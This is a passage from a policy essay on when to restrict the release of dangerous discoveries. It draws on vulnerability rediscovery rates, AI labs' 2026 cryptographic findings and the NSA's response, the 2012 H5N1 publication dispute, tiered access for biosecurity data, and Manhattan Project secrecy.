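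Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris made a higher estimate in *Taking Stock* (2017), that others rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and counted cases in which two people had reported the same flaw.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of flaws. The RAND flaws belonged to specialists who wanted exploits that would last and so probably favoured flaws that were hard to find. Herr and his colleagues mostly counted flaws reported to popular projects, some of which paid rewards and attracted many searchers with similar tools. Their data also included duplicate reports that the public never saw, while Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when somebody made it public. If a foreign intelligence service found one of the 207 RAND flaws and kept quiet, Ablon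 and Bogart counted that flaw as still secret.

The age of the flaws also matters, because a stockpile contains many old ones that have already proved hard to find. RAND also reported that a quarter of flaws became public within about a year and a half of their discovery. That is about 17% a year if spread evenly, which is close to the higher estimate. The 5.7% figure therefore probably understates the risk for a newly found flaw.

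A rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year gives about a 1% chance of rediscovery during the ten-week PHP embargo, and a rate of 20% gives about 4%. Yet three parties reported the same underlying problem in PHP within two weeks in August 2026. They were not wholly independent, since one was working under a programme run by another. But the 2017 estimates predate AI models that can search code, and those estimates are very likely too low now.

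If outsiders are likely to find a flaw themselves, telling fewer people does little to keep it secret. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding it in a year, and each person who knows has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier. With 50 people in the circle, the total chance of losing the secret in a year is about 20.4%. Cutting the circle to five lowers that only to about 20.04%, and could exclude 45 people able to help with the repair.

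The rediscovery estimates don't separate honest finders from attackers. A researcher who finds the flaw again and reports it to the maker usually speeds up the fix.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An AI developer that restricts a model has to expect others to build something comparable. Two graduates built a model comparable to GPT-2 within six months. The time lag between the best closed models and the best models whose weights anyone can download gives a rough idea of how long this takes.

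Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2024 that open models had reached the scores of closed ones between 5 and 22 months later, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. In December 2026 one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, but did not say who had made them. Those estimates were for Chinese models in general, whether or not anyone can download them.

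An average over many tests may be a poor measure of a particular dangerous skill. A model can match a rival in programming and still be much worse at finding new mathematics. The measured lag between closed and open models also starts only when the closed model becomes public, so it leaves out the months when the developer used it privately. If a developer finds something with an unreleased model, outsiders with open weights may be behind by those months plus the measured lag. But once a sufficiently capable open model exists, nobody can stop its users from using it to look for the same thing.

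### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Browsers, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography, most of which depends on mathematical problems believed to be too hard to solve quickly. For RSA, the problem is factoring large numbers. A newer family of systems uses shorter keys and depends on a problem about elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published "post-quantum" replacements, which mostly depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points.

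In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because these flaws are mathematical and have always existed, nobody can patch them, and users have to move to different algorithms. The companies said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish the methods or the exact dates.

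VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the companies had been discussing the subject privately since the summer, months before the news came out. Google had made similar but lesser progress. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they now believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Two laboratories made such discoveries within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third with a comparable model could too. The evidence is weaker than if the discoveries were unconnected, because the companies train their models on much the same published mathematics and would naturally test them on the same well-known systems. The companies also did not say they had found the same weakness.

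### The suspicion before the announcement

Some outsiders had already speculated that AI laboratories were holding back results too dangerous to publish. *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, by the mathematician Cook (2026), recorded this speculation on 28 November, four days before the first official warning. AI had recently helped to prove theorems in many areas of mathematics, but cryptography was "conspicuously missing" from the list. This is the same inference Flerov made, but with better grounds in one respect. The laboratories were still publishing plenty of other mathematics, so the gap could not be explained by their having moved on to other work.

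Cook also noted that proving something mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, does not break any encryption. An attack needs a new idea, and he thought finding one would be harder for AI than settling a known conjecture. That would explain the missing results even if nobody is keeping any secret.

The silence was also incomplete. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves using starting values from the NSA, and cryptographers had long suspected the agency of choosing those values to create a backdoor. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reported that Anthropic researchers published a result in mid-October, which Cook thought cleared the curves. On 30 November, Anthropic also published an attack on some lattice problems. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*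 (SMBlog, 2026) that the attack would require a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

The companies were withholding something, as people suspected, but anyone who took this to mean that they could already read everyone's messages was wrong. The suspicion was also of very little use to an attacker, because no one could work out from the absence of papers which systems were weak.

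### What the warning gave away

On 2 December, the NSA advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. The NSA and two other US agencies said these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agencies did not say which algorithms were affected.

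Within hours, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He inferred this from the list of algorithms that the NSA had told operators to look for in their systems. The list included elliptic curves other than two large ones, so it covered P-256, which much of the web uses. It also included a kind of signature that relies on another popular curve of about the same size, but it did not include RSA. Because the warning credited AI companies and mentioned no advance in building quantum computers, he also thought that the attack ran on ordinary computers.

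Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's older guidance had already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA with long keys, so he would have expected the same choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack. He is right that these choices prove little, but other signs are harder to explain as old policy. The NSA now accepted a widely available combination of old and new methods that it had previously opposed, which at least suggests haste. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, also pointed out that Google's Chrome browser was dropping certificates based on P-256 in particular.

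Other clues conflicted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quoted a post by Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, telling people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. SMBlog concluded the opposite about RSA, reasoning that the NSA would not still accept it if AI had made progress on factoring. Otto linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice paper, which the companies later said was unrelated. Anthropic had published that harmless result two days before the warning and so, perhaps without meaning to, had given people something else to suspect.

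A public warning of about a page and a few visible reactions were enough for outsiders to identify a plausible target within a day. Nobody has published the method, but that may not keep it secret, since a vague rumour about PHP was enough for one company to find the flaw in a night. An attack on a curve that mathematicians have studied for decades is surely much harder to find than a bug, but anyone with a strong model and a lot of computing power now knows roughly where to start.

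The warning was probably worth giving despite this drawback. The circumstances were about as favourable to restricted release as they could be. Unlike a software patch, the remedy for a weak curve gives attackers nothing to study, because it consists of other existing algorithms. The agencies could therefore give everybody the remedy and keep the method secret, and defenders could begin work as early as they would have after full publication.

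The repair is slow, however. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, a move they had expected to take several more years. Google's target is 2029, the deadline for US federal agencies is 2030, and the British authorities want organisations to finish the most important work by the start of 2031. If rivals are only months behind, outsiders will probably discover the weakness long before most of this work is complete. Some of the harm cannot be undone, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have an attack. Each month between the first private talks and the December warning gave them more time to record messages, though VandeHei reported that the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected.

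Wang suspects that the secret is much older than 2026. In 2015, the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list and told suppliers still using RSA not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves. It gave quantum computers as the reason, but they threatened RSA just as much. Wang thinks the agency already knew of an expensive attack on 256-bit curves, and admitted the danger only when AI models began to find it. If he is right, this is another case like differential cryptanalysis, with about eleven years between the secret discovery and the rediscovery. He has no direct evidence, and the agency had a simpler motive for its 2015 advice, which was to spare suppliers from changing systems twice. But the NSA's history of keeping such secrets now leads people like Wang to suspect more of them.

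### The request to pause research

The government also tried to limit what the companies would discover next. In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, two people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but was not sure that every company had complied. He said intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption.

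The same two people said the NSA was considering further measures. Staff doing sensitive cryptography work would need security clearances, the agency would see important findings first, and the companies would limit how customers could use their models for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to see it.

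The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies while advancing research that improved national security. In the parts of the statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA neither confirmed nor denied asking for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had not mentioned a pause in their joint statement, though they had announced new safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

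Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The reported figures partly support his objection. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, about two thirds of a 90-day lead. The comparison is rough because Anthropic stopped only one kind of research, while the 90 days refer to models in general. Foreign laboratories may also need more than 90 days to repeat a discovery made with an unreleased model.

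### The NSA's earlier review of papers

The agency had tried to control cryptography research before. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the main professional society for electrical engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break arms export law. He said he was writing as a private citizen. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, but withdrew the order after protests.

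Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, wanted a more orderly system. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a group of academics and officials, which recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restrictions would harm research the public needed to protect its own data.

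The arrangement's weakness became obvious in 1989, when the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer, got hold of a copy and posted it online. Biham and Shamir soon broke one of Merkle's ciphers, to the benefit of people who might have relied on it. They used differential cryptanalysis, the technique that the NSA had wanted to keep secret in the 1970s.

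In one way the NSA's position was stronger in 2026 than around 1980. Earlier it had to persuade scattered academics, any of whom could work with pencil and paper, whereas now it could call the three companies that owned the most capable models. It also asked for more. The earlier review applied to papers already written, so researchers who agreed to withhold one could still continue their work, while a pause stops the discovery itself. But the agency could now do less about everyone else, because capable AI laboratories exist outside the United States and don't have to comply with its requests.

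### Goldwasser's case for careful disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, distinguished between disclosing attacks and discovering them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted that laboratories should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, particularly while defenders need time to assess and repair those systems. She welcomed closer cooperation between companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, but opposed slowing the research itself.

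One of Goldwasser's reasons is that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. An untested system may be as weak as a broken one without anyone knowing. Her other reason is that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by careful researchers does not stop their adversaries. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in public confidence in cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which have interests of their own, cited it with approval.

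The difficulty for Goldwasser's position is theft. A spy could steal any attack that a laboratory discovers and give it to an adversary who could not have found it alone. A pause prevents this, but it does not stop an adversary who can find the attack independently, and in that case it also deprives defenders of the warning they would otherwise have had. Which danger is greater depends on how secure the laboratories are and how close their rivals are to the same discoveries. If the reported 90 days are even roughly right, a rival would soon be able to find the attacks without stealing them, and Goldwasser has the stronger argument. If foreign laboratories are really years away, the intelligence officials have good reason to worry about creating such attacks in companies that, as VandeHei noted, still police their own security.

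## Pathogen research and the search for a need-to-know channel

Health officials in 2011 could not separate the useful details of Fouchier's bird flu research from the dangerous ones, although agencies that later warned about weak cryptography could separate the two in their warnings. Restricted release would have required a channel for sharing the details with only some people. The US government said in December 2011 that it was working on one, but it had not built it when the research came out in full the following spring and summer.

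### Two papers and a promised channel

The second bird flu paper came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Like Fouchier's team, it used ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough stand-in for people. About 60% of people known to have caught the natural virus had died, though the true share was probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and before these experiments nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread between mammals.

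The US government had funded both projects, and in October 2011 it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members received them by courier, with orders to destroy them afterwards. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers.

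The board unanimously advised leaving out the methods and mutations. Its members explained in a statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they had found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They knew of no earlier case of such advice in the life sciences.

The advice was not binding, but the researchers and both journals accepted it. *Science*, which had Fouchier's paper, did so on the condition that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Without such a channel, leaving out the details would have kept them from flu laboratories as well as from terrorists.

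### The WHO meeting in Geneva

In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating.

The participants read the full and shortened papers under tight security and discussed how a channel might work, including who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how it would send out the details and whether recipients could keep them confidential. They concluded that leaving out the details was "not viable" for these two papers, because public health laboratories needed the information urgently and nobody could set up a channel quickly enough under so many countries' laws.

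Some participants also objected that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing because the teams had used well-known methods. But this applies only to people who were already skilled, and the board had worried about less capable groups too. The meeting report's only comment on leaks is that confidentiality would be hard to maintain among many scattered recipients. It does not estimate how soon a leak might happen.

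CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group's members all agreed that nobody could build a need-to-know channel quickly, but disagreed on what to do instead. Most wanted to publish in full after a delay, but Paul Keim, who chaired the biosecurity board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, did not support that.

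Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought the group was likely to oppose restrictions because it contained so many scientists and because the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement on sharing flu viruses. That is a good reason to discount the group's preference for publication, but a weaker reason to doubt its finding about the channel, since Keim and Fauci had a strong motive to say that such a channel was feasible.

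### Why the board changed its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and received a classified security briefing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that all 18 voting members present favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

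One reason was that the viruses now looked less dangerous. Kawaoka's had not killed the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier had clarified that his altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, not when they caught it through the air. The majority concluded that neither paper would help anybody do serious harm in the near term.

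The six dissenters reached the opposite conclusion from the same data on Fouchier's virus. They thought the virus spread through the air and still appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain, which was known to be deadly to humans. They believed the paper gave information that someone could soon misuse.

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new evidence about how H5N1 was changing in the wild, and thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them. The dissenters replied that a virus in nature might evolve differently from one in a laboratory, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that surveillance at the time was too slow to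 catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

The dissenters had a strong point about surveillance, because a list of mutations is not much use to a country that rarely tests its poultry. But their argument supports better surveillance at least as much as it supports secrecy, and some laboratories could already use the list. The board later admitted that such decisions rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

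The remaining reason was that there was still no need-to-know channel. Kenneth Berns, a board member and geneticist at the University of Florida, told Holtcamp that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work". He said there was no good international way to pass on the details, and no agency would take on the job. Michael Imperiale, another member, gave a similar account in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). He said the government had led the board to expect a way of sharing the details with people who needed to know, then told it in March that legal and security problems made this impossible.

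The board's official account is milder. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) says that officials had not yet found a need-to-know channel but were still looking. The board's March findings urgently call for such a channel but do not list its absence among the majority's reasons for publishing.

It is therefore hard to say how much the missing channel mattered. The reassuring data could easily explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper. The vote on Fouchier's was closer. If restricted release had been available and four of the twelve members in the majority had chosen it, the board would have voted 10 to 8 against full publication. Nobody has published a count of how many would have chosen it. Berns and Imperiale describe a board left with the two choices that the leak argument allows, publication or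 secrecy, because the government had failed to provide a third.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the meeting, and accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reported that Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected the charge. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) quoted Osterholm's further complaint that the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

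### The legal obstacles

American law made it easy to publish the papers and possible to classify them in some circumstances, but it offered very few ways to share them only with people who needed to know. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains the rules.

A 1985 presidential directive says that the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify them where national security requires control. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or had produced for it, and may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security. Classification would also have defeated the purpose of a need-to-know channel, because few flu researchers in Indonesia or Egypt were likely to have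 the American security clearance needed to read classified material.

If the government had kept the details in an unclassified database, the Freedom of Information Act would have applied to them. Anyone can request records from a federal agency, which has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, even if the agency does not own the information. The agency does not have to obtain records that only the researchers hold. The government could therefore protect the details most safely by never possessing them, but it was also supposed to distribute them.

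Export controls caused the most trouble in practice. They cover information about dangerous pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves, but exempt basic research that scientists share openly. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* points out that research loses the exemption once somebody restricts it. A scientist could publish all the details of a study without a licence, but after agreeing to withhold some for security could need a licence to discuss them with a foreign colleague, even one in the same American laboratory.

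Fouchier and Kawaoka discovered this when they agreed to the board's first recommendation. Before the March meeting, officials had to get export licences from both the American and Dutch governments so that foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts read paper copies and had to return them. Even after the board backed publication, the Dutch government would not let Fouchier send his manuscript to *Science* without a licence. He and his lawyers thought the law exempted his work as basic research, but he applied for a licence and received it in late April. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one. An appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without settling the question.

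The controls were also poorly targeted. They made it difficult for a Dutch virologist to show his work to a WHO adviser but did not stop Americans from sharing the details with each other inside the United States.

The channel also faced a political obstacle. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had agreed in 2011, after years of negotiation, to provide virus samples in return for a share of the benefits. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's research had begun with such samples. Countries such as Indonesia might have stopped supplying them if they found that Americans were deciding whether they could see the results. That would have damaged the surveillance the channel was meant to serve.

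The Department of Health and Human Services eventually judged that controlled access was not feasible for the two papers. The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome the problems, since the government already vets the scientists who handle dangerous pathogens and has long experience of restricting documents. But the 14 weeks between the promise of a channel and the board's second meeting were too little time to change the law and set up a new organisation.

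### Who could have run it

John Steinbruner's plan avoided some of these obstacles by giving the job to the WHO, which already had a committee that oversaw all research on the smallpox virus. Besides screen-only reading and a log of readers, he wanted an international committee to approve research on the most dangerous pathogens, decide who could read the results and hold those readers to account, according to his comments collected by Fouchier and colleagues. He expected countries to take some time to agree to give a new body binding powers, but a temporary committee could deal with the two flu papers until then.

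Steinbruner particularly wanted to stop security officials from controlling the process. He expected them to vet scientists by citizenship and turn away people from countries where terrorists had found refuge. People had already died of H5N1 in some of those countries, which were among the most likely places for a pandemic to start. He wanted the committee to judge applicants on their qualifications instead.

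Kwok-Yung Yuen suggested a simpler plan in the same set of comments. He would have given the mutations, but not necessarily the methods, to the directors of all the public health laboratories in the WHO's surveillance network once they had signed a confidentiality agreement. The network already existed, and each recipient had an obvious need for the information. The plan would have left out vaccine developers and university researchers, and a skilled reader who knew the mutations might not have needed the methods. Still, it was the most practical plan on offer, and unfortunately no one tried it.

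Neither plan would have removed the need for national governments to grant export licences. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, proposed using the licensing process to control access. She argued that a licence application gives officials an orderly and lawful way to decide whether to share restricted details, and with whom. Her proposal could rely on existing licensing offices, but they would have to judge each foreign recipient separately, which might be tolerable for five laboratories but would be very slow for a hundred.

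The WHO told its members in 2012 that a need-to-know channel might be useful in future, and Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, asked for one to be ready next time. *Nature*'s editors, however, decided in 2012 that they would not in general leave out key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the editor-in-chief, later told the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that nobody had worked out who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients and by what criteria, or how a university could keep the information confidential. He added that other scientists could not check or build on a result if they could not see its methods.

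The government also had little reason to build a channel that it would seldom use. Harris counted only six manuscripts that the government had sent to the board in more than a decade. When the NIH reviewed 785 projects involving the most dangerous pathogens under a new policy in 2012, it classed ten as research of concern. As of June 2017, no federal agency had reported asking researchers to leave out details under that policy. Yet setting up a channel takes about as much work for one paper as for fifty. If officials wait until they have a dangerous paper, they will not have time to set one up, as happened in 2012.

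### What leaked and what did not

People sometimes cite the H5N1 case as proof that restricted sharing fails, but it cannot show whether the channel's users would have kept the secret, because the attempt to set up the channel failed.

The review itself offers a little evidence. About 46 members and advisers of the board had seen Fouchier's details by late November 2011, and *Science* published his paper on 22 June 2012. No leak of the full details in those seven months is publicly known. If Fouchier's rule meant that a secret shared with ten people had an even chance of leaking within a year, a group of 46 would have had only about a one-in-six chance of keeping it for seven months. The lack of a known leak therefore counts against his rule, but not decisively. At the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the group would almost certainly have kept the secret, so the outcome cannot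 show whether that rate is too high or too low.

Osterholm's letter, however, did leak. It revealed that Fouchier had told the board about an unpublished result that went further than his manuscript, but it did not include the details needed to repeat that result. The board had just advised keeping information of this kind out of the published paper. Because the letter was about a policy dispute, its leak was more like the deliberate government leaks that Pozen and Fenster describe than like the theft of a recipe, but outsiders still learned from it that there was more to find.

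### Four criteria for restricting a result

In November 2012, the board set out when H5N1 research might need something other than ordinary publication. By this it meant changing the content, delaying publication or limiting who received the results. It listed four criteria:

1. The research produces a virus that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or has some comparable property, and so could do substantial harm to people or animals.
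2. The harm could happen in the near term.
3. Vaccines, drugs and other protections are missing, in short supply, not very effective or easy to overcome.
4. Someone could misuse the results with little or no further information, using skills, equipment and materials that are easy to get.

A result does not have to meet all four. The board thought a terrible enough virus might justify restriction even if the danger were years away or the work were hard to copy.

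The third criterion is how long a fix would take. The board said it might be right to delay releasing a result until protections were tested and widely available. This gives a restriction a purpose and an end, which the December 2011 advice lacked. For pandemic flu, however, that end could be many years away.

The board had split over Fouchier's paper on the question the fourth criterion addresses. Writing the criterion down does not settle such disputes, because two experts can agree on its wording and still disagree about how much skill a terrorist group would need. The board acknowledged this and asked for decisions based on evidence, but did not say what evidence would be enough.

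The criteria also don't address the leak argument. They help decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish, but not whether a restriction would hold or whether outsiders would soon find the same thing. A result could meet all four criteria and still be pointless to restrict if several other laboratories were a month from the same discovery. The board said designing a system of controlled access was beyond the scope of its report.

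### A toxin sequence withheld in 2013

In the first important case after H5N1, researchers withheld much less information. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers from a team at the California Department of Public Health about a botulinum toxin found in a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known. The researchers believed this one was a new type, the first in about 40 years, and that no existing antitoxin would work against it. After consulting several US government agencies, they agreed to leave out its genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

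In theory, this was close to an ideal use of the board's criteria. The authors published the finding so that doctors would know about the threat, withheld a single item that most readers did not need, and named a condition for ending the restriction. They did not need a new channel because they could arrange the restriction directly with the journal.

But the main claim was wrong. Another US government team publicly released the sequence a little over a year later, and the toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. In 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

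Secrecy had made this error harder to catch. Anyone with the sequence could have compared it with those of known toxins and begun to doubt that the toxin was entirely new. Without it, scientists outside a small circle had to take the original team's word for the danger that justified the secrecy. For over a year, doctors and emergency planners had reason to worry about a poison with no treatment. A laboratory also needed the toxin itself to test the antitoxin, so withholding the sequence does not explain the whole delay. Nobody seems to have measured how much research it held up. In July 2016, Harris was still repeating the mistaken claim that the toxin resisted available treatments.

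The leak argument overlooks this cost of restricted release, which arises when the secret is kept. A need-to-know channel would have reduced it, because even five independent toxin laboratories with access to the sequence could probably have raised the alarm within weeks.

### Tiered access for a study of AI-designed proteins

A working channel finally appeared in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is ordering part of something dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software would no longer recognise them. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The software missed many of the redesigned versions.

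The Microsoft-led team treated the result like a software flaw. It told the makers of the screening software in confidence and helped them write patches before publishing anything. The patched tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. *Science* then published the paper without the most hazardous data and code. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, said this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

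A non-profit organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the rest. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from summaries to working software. A researcher who wants something has to apply, and biosecurity experts review the application. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. These rules answer most of Campbell's questions:

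| Question | H5N1 papers, 2012 | AI protein study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the restricted details? | No agency would take the job | IBBIS |
| Who chooses the recipients? | Not settled | IBBIS, with a committee of biosecurity experts |
| What does an applicant have to show? | A legitimate need, not defined further | Identity, institution and intended use |
| What keeps recipients from passing details on? | Not settled | A signed agreement with non-disclosure terms |

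The last answer is the weakest, because a signed agreement cannot retrieve a file once someone has copied it. It does discourage honest people from being careless, and it makes it possible to hold someone responsible after a leak.

Several things made this channel easier to build. The US Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover records held only by a private organisation in Switzerland. The authors planned the arrangement before publication, not after a public row had begun. Above all, few people needed the restricted material. The software makers who had to act already had it, and a surveillance laboratory or an ordinary biologist could learn what mattered from the published paper. In the 2012 H5N1 case, the people who needed the details were spread across the world's flu laboratories. The IBBIS arrangement therefore shows that a channel is possible when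 a small group can carry out the repair, but the H5N1 case required one that could serve a larger, scattered group.

There is very little evidence yet on how well the system works, and no count of applications, refusals or breaches appears to be public. Such figures would help show whether it refuses nearly everyone, which would amount to secrecy, or approves nearly everyone, which would protect very little.

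### Graded access to biological data

Others want to apply the same idea to whole classes of data. Biological AI models learn from genetic sequences and experimental results, so developers without access to the most dangerous data may be unable to build the most dangerous models. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* five "Biosecurity Data Levels" modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover a narrow class of new data that could teach a model how changes to a virus make it more dangerous.

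Restricting only new data is sensible, because it is too late to withhold what is already public. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. In 2025 a group that included Pannu showed that further training on publicly available virus data could restore some of the missing ability. Anyone could download both the model and the data, so the omission was only a modest obstacle.

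Graded access has been used for longer in fields where it isn't meant to stop weapons. Since 2007, the NIH has run a database called dbGaP that lets approved researchers use people's genetic and medical data. Applicants describe their project, and a committee checks that it fits what the people who gave the data agreed to. By 2014, dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to data from 304 studies, and they had published 924 papers using it. So a need-to-know channel for biological data can serve thousands of scientists without halting research. But dbGaP protects patients' privacy, and few spies or terrorists have had much reason to attack it, so its record is weak evidence of how well a channel for pathogen data would withstand them.

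GISAID, the database through which laboratories share flu and coronavirus sequences, is closer to what Yuen had in mind. Users register under their own names and promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not to share the data with unregistered people. Because of these terms, countries shared sequences they might otherwise have withheld, and scientists relied on the database throughout the COVID-19 pandemic.

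GISAID's troubles have been over who decides on access. In March 2023 it suspended several scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. It accused them of breaking its terms, which they denied, and soon restored their access. Critics complained that it made such decisions without a clear process or an independent appeal. Steinbruner had worried about security officials shutting out scientists because of their nationality. The GISAID dispute suggests that a scientific organisation can also misuse control over access, or at least appear to, and that a channel for hazardous data would need a way to challenge its decisions from the start.

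## What near-total secrecy demands and costs

A holder who will not publish and cannot build a channel that outsiders trust can still try near-total secrecy. The leak argument recommends it as the alternative to publication. The best-known attempt is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945.

### Half a million workers and one secret

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), draws on a once-secret report on the project's staff. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, but turnover was so high that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. At the Hanford construction site in Washington state, a fifth of the workforce left in an average month.

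The army protected the secret by telling most of these people very little. The vast majority did not know what the project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, he learned only that it was secret. Far fewer people could have given away the bomb's design, since Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that produced it, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

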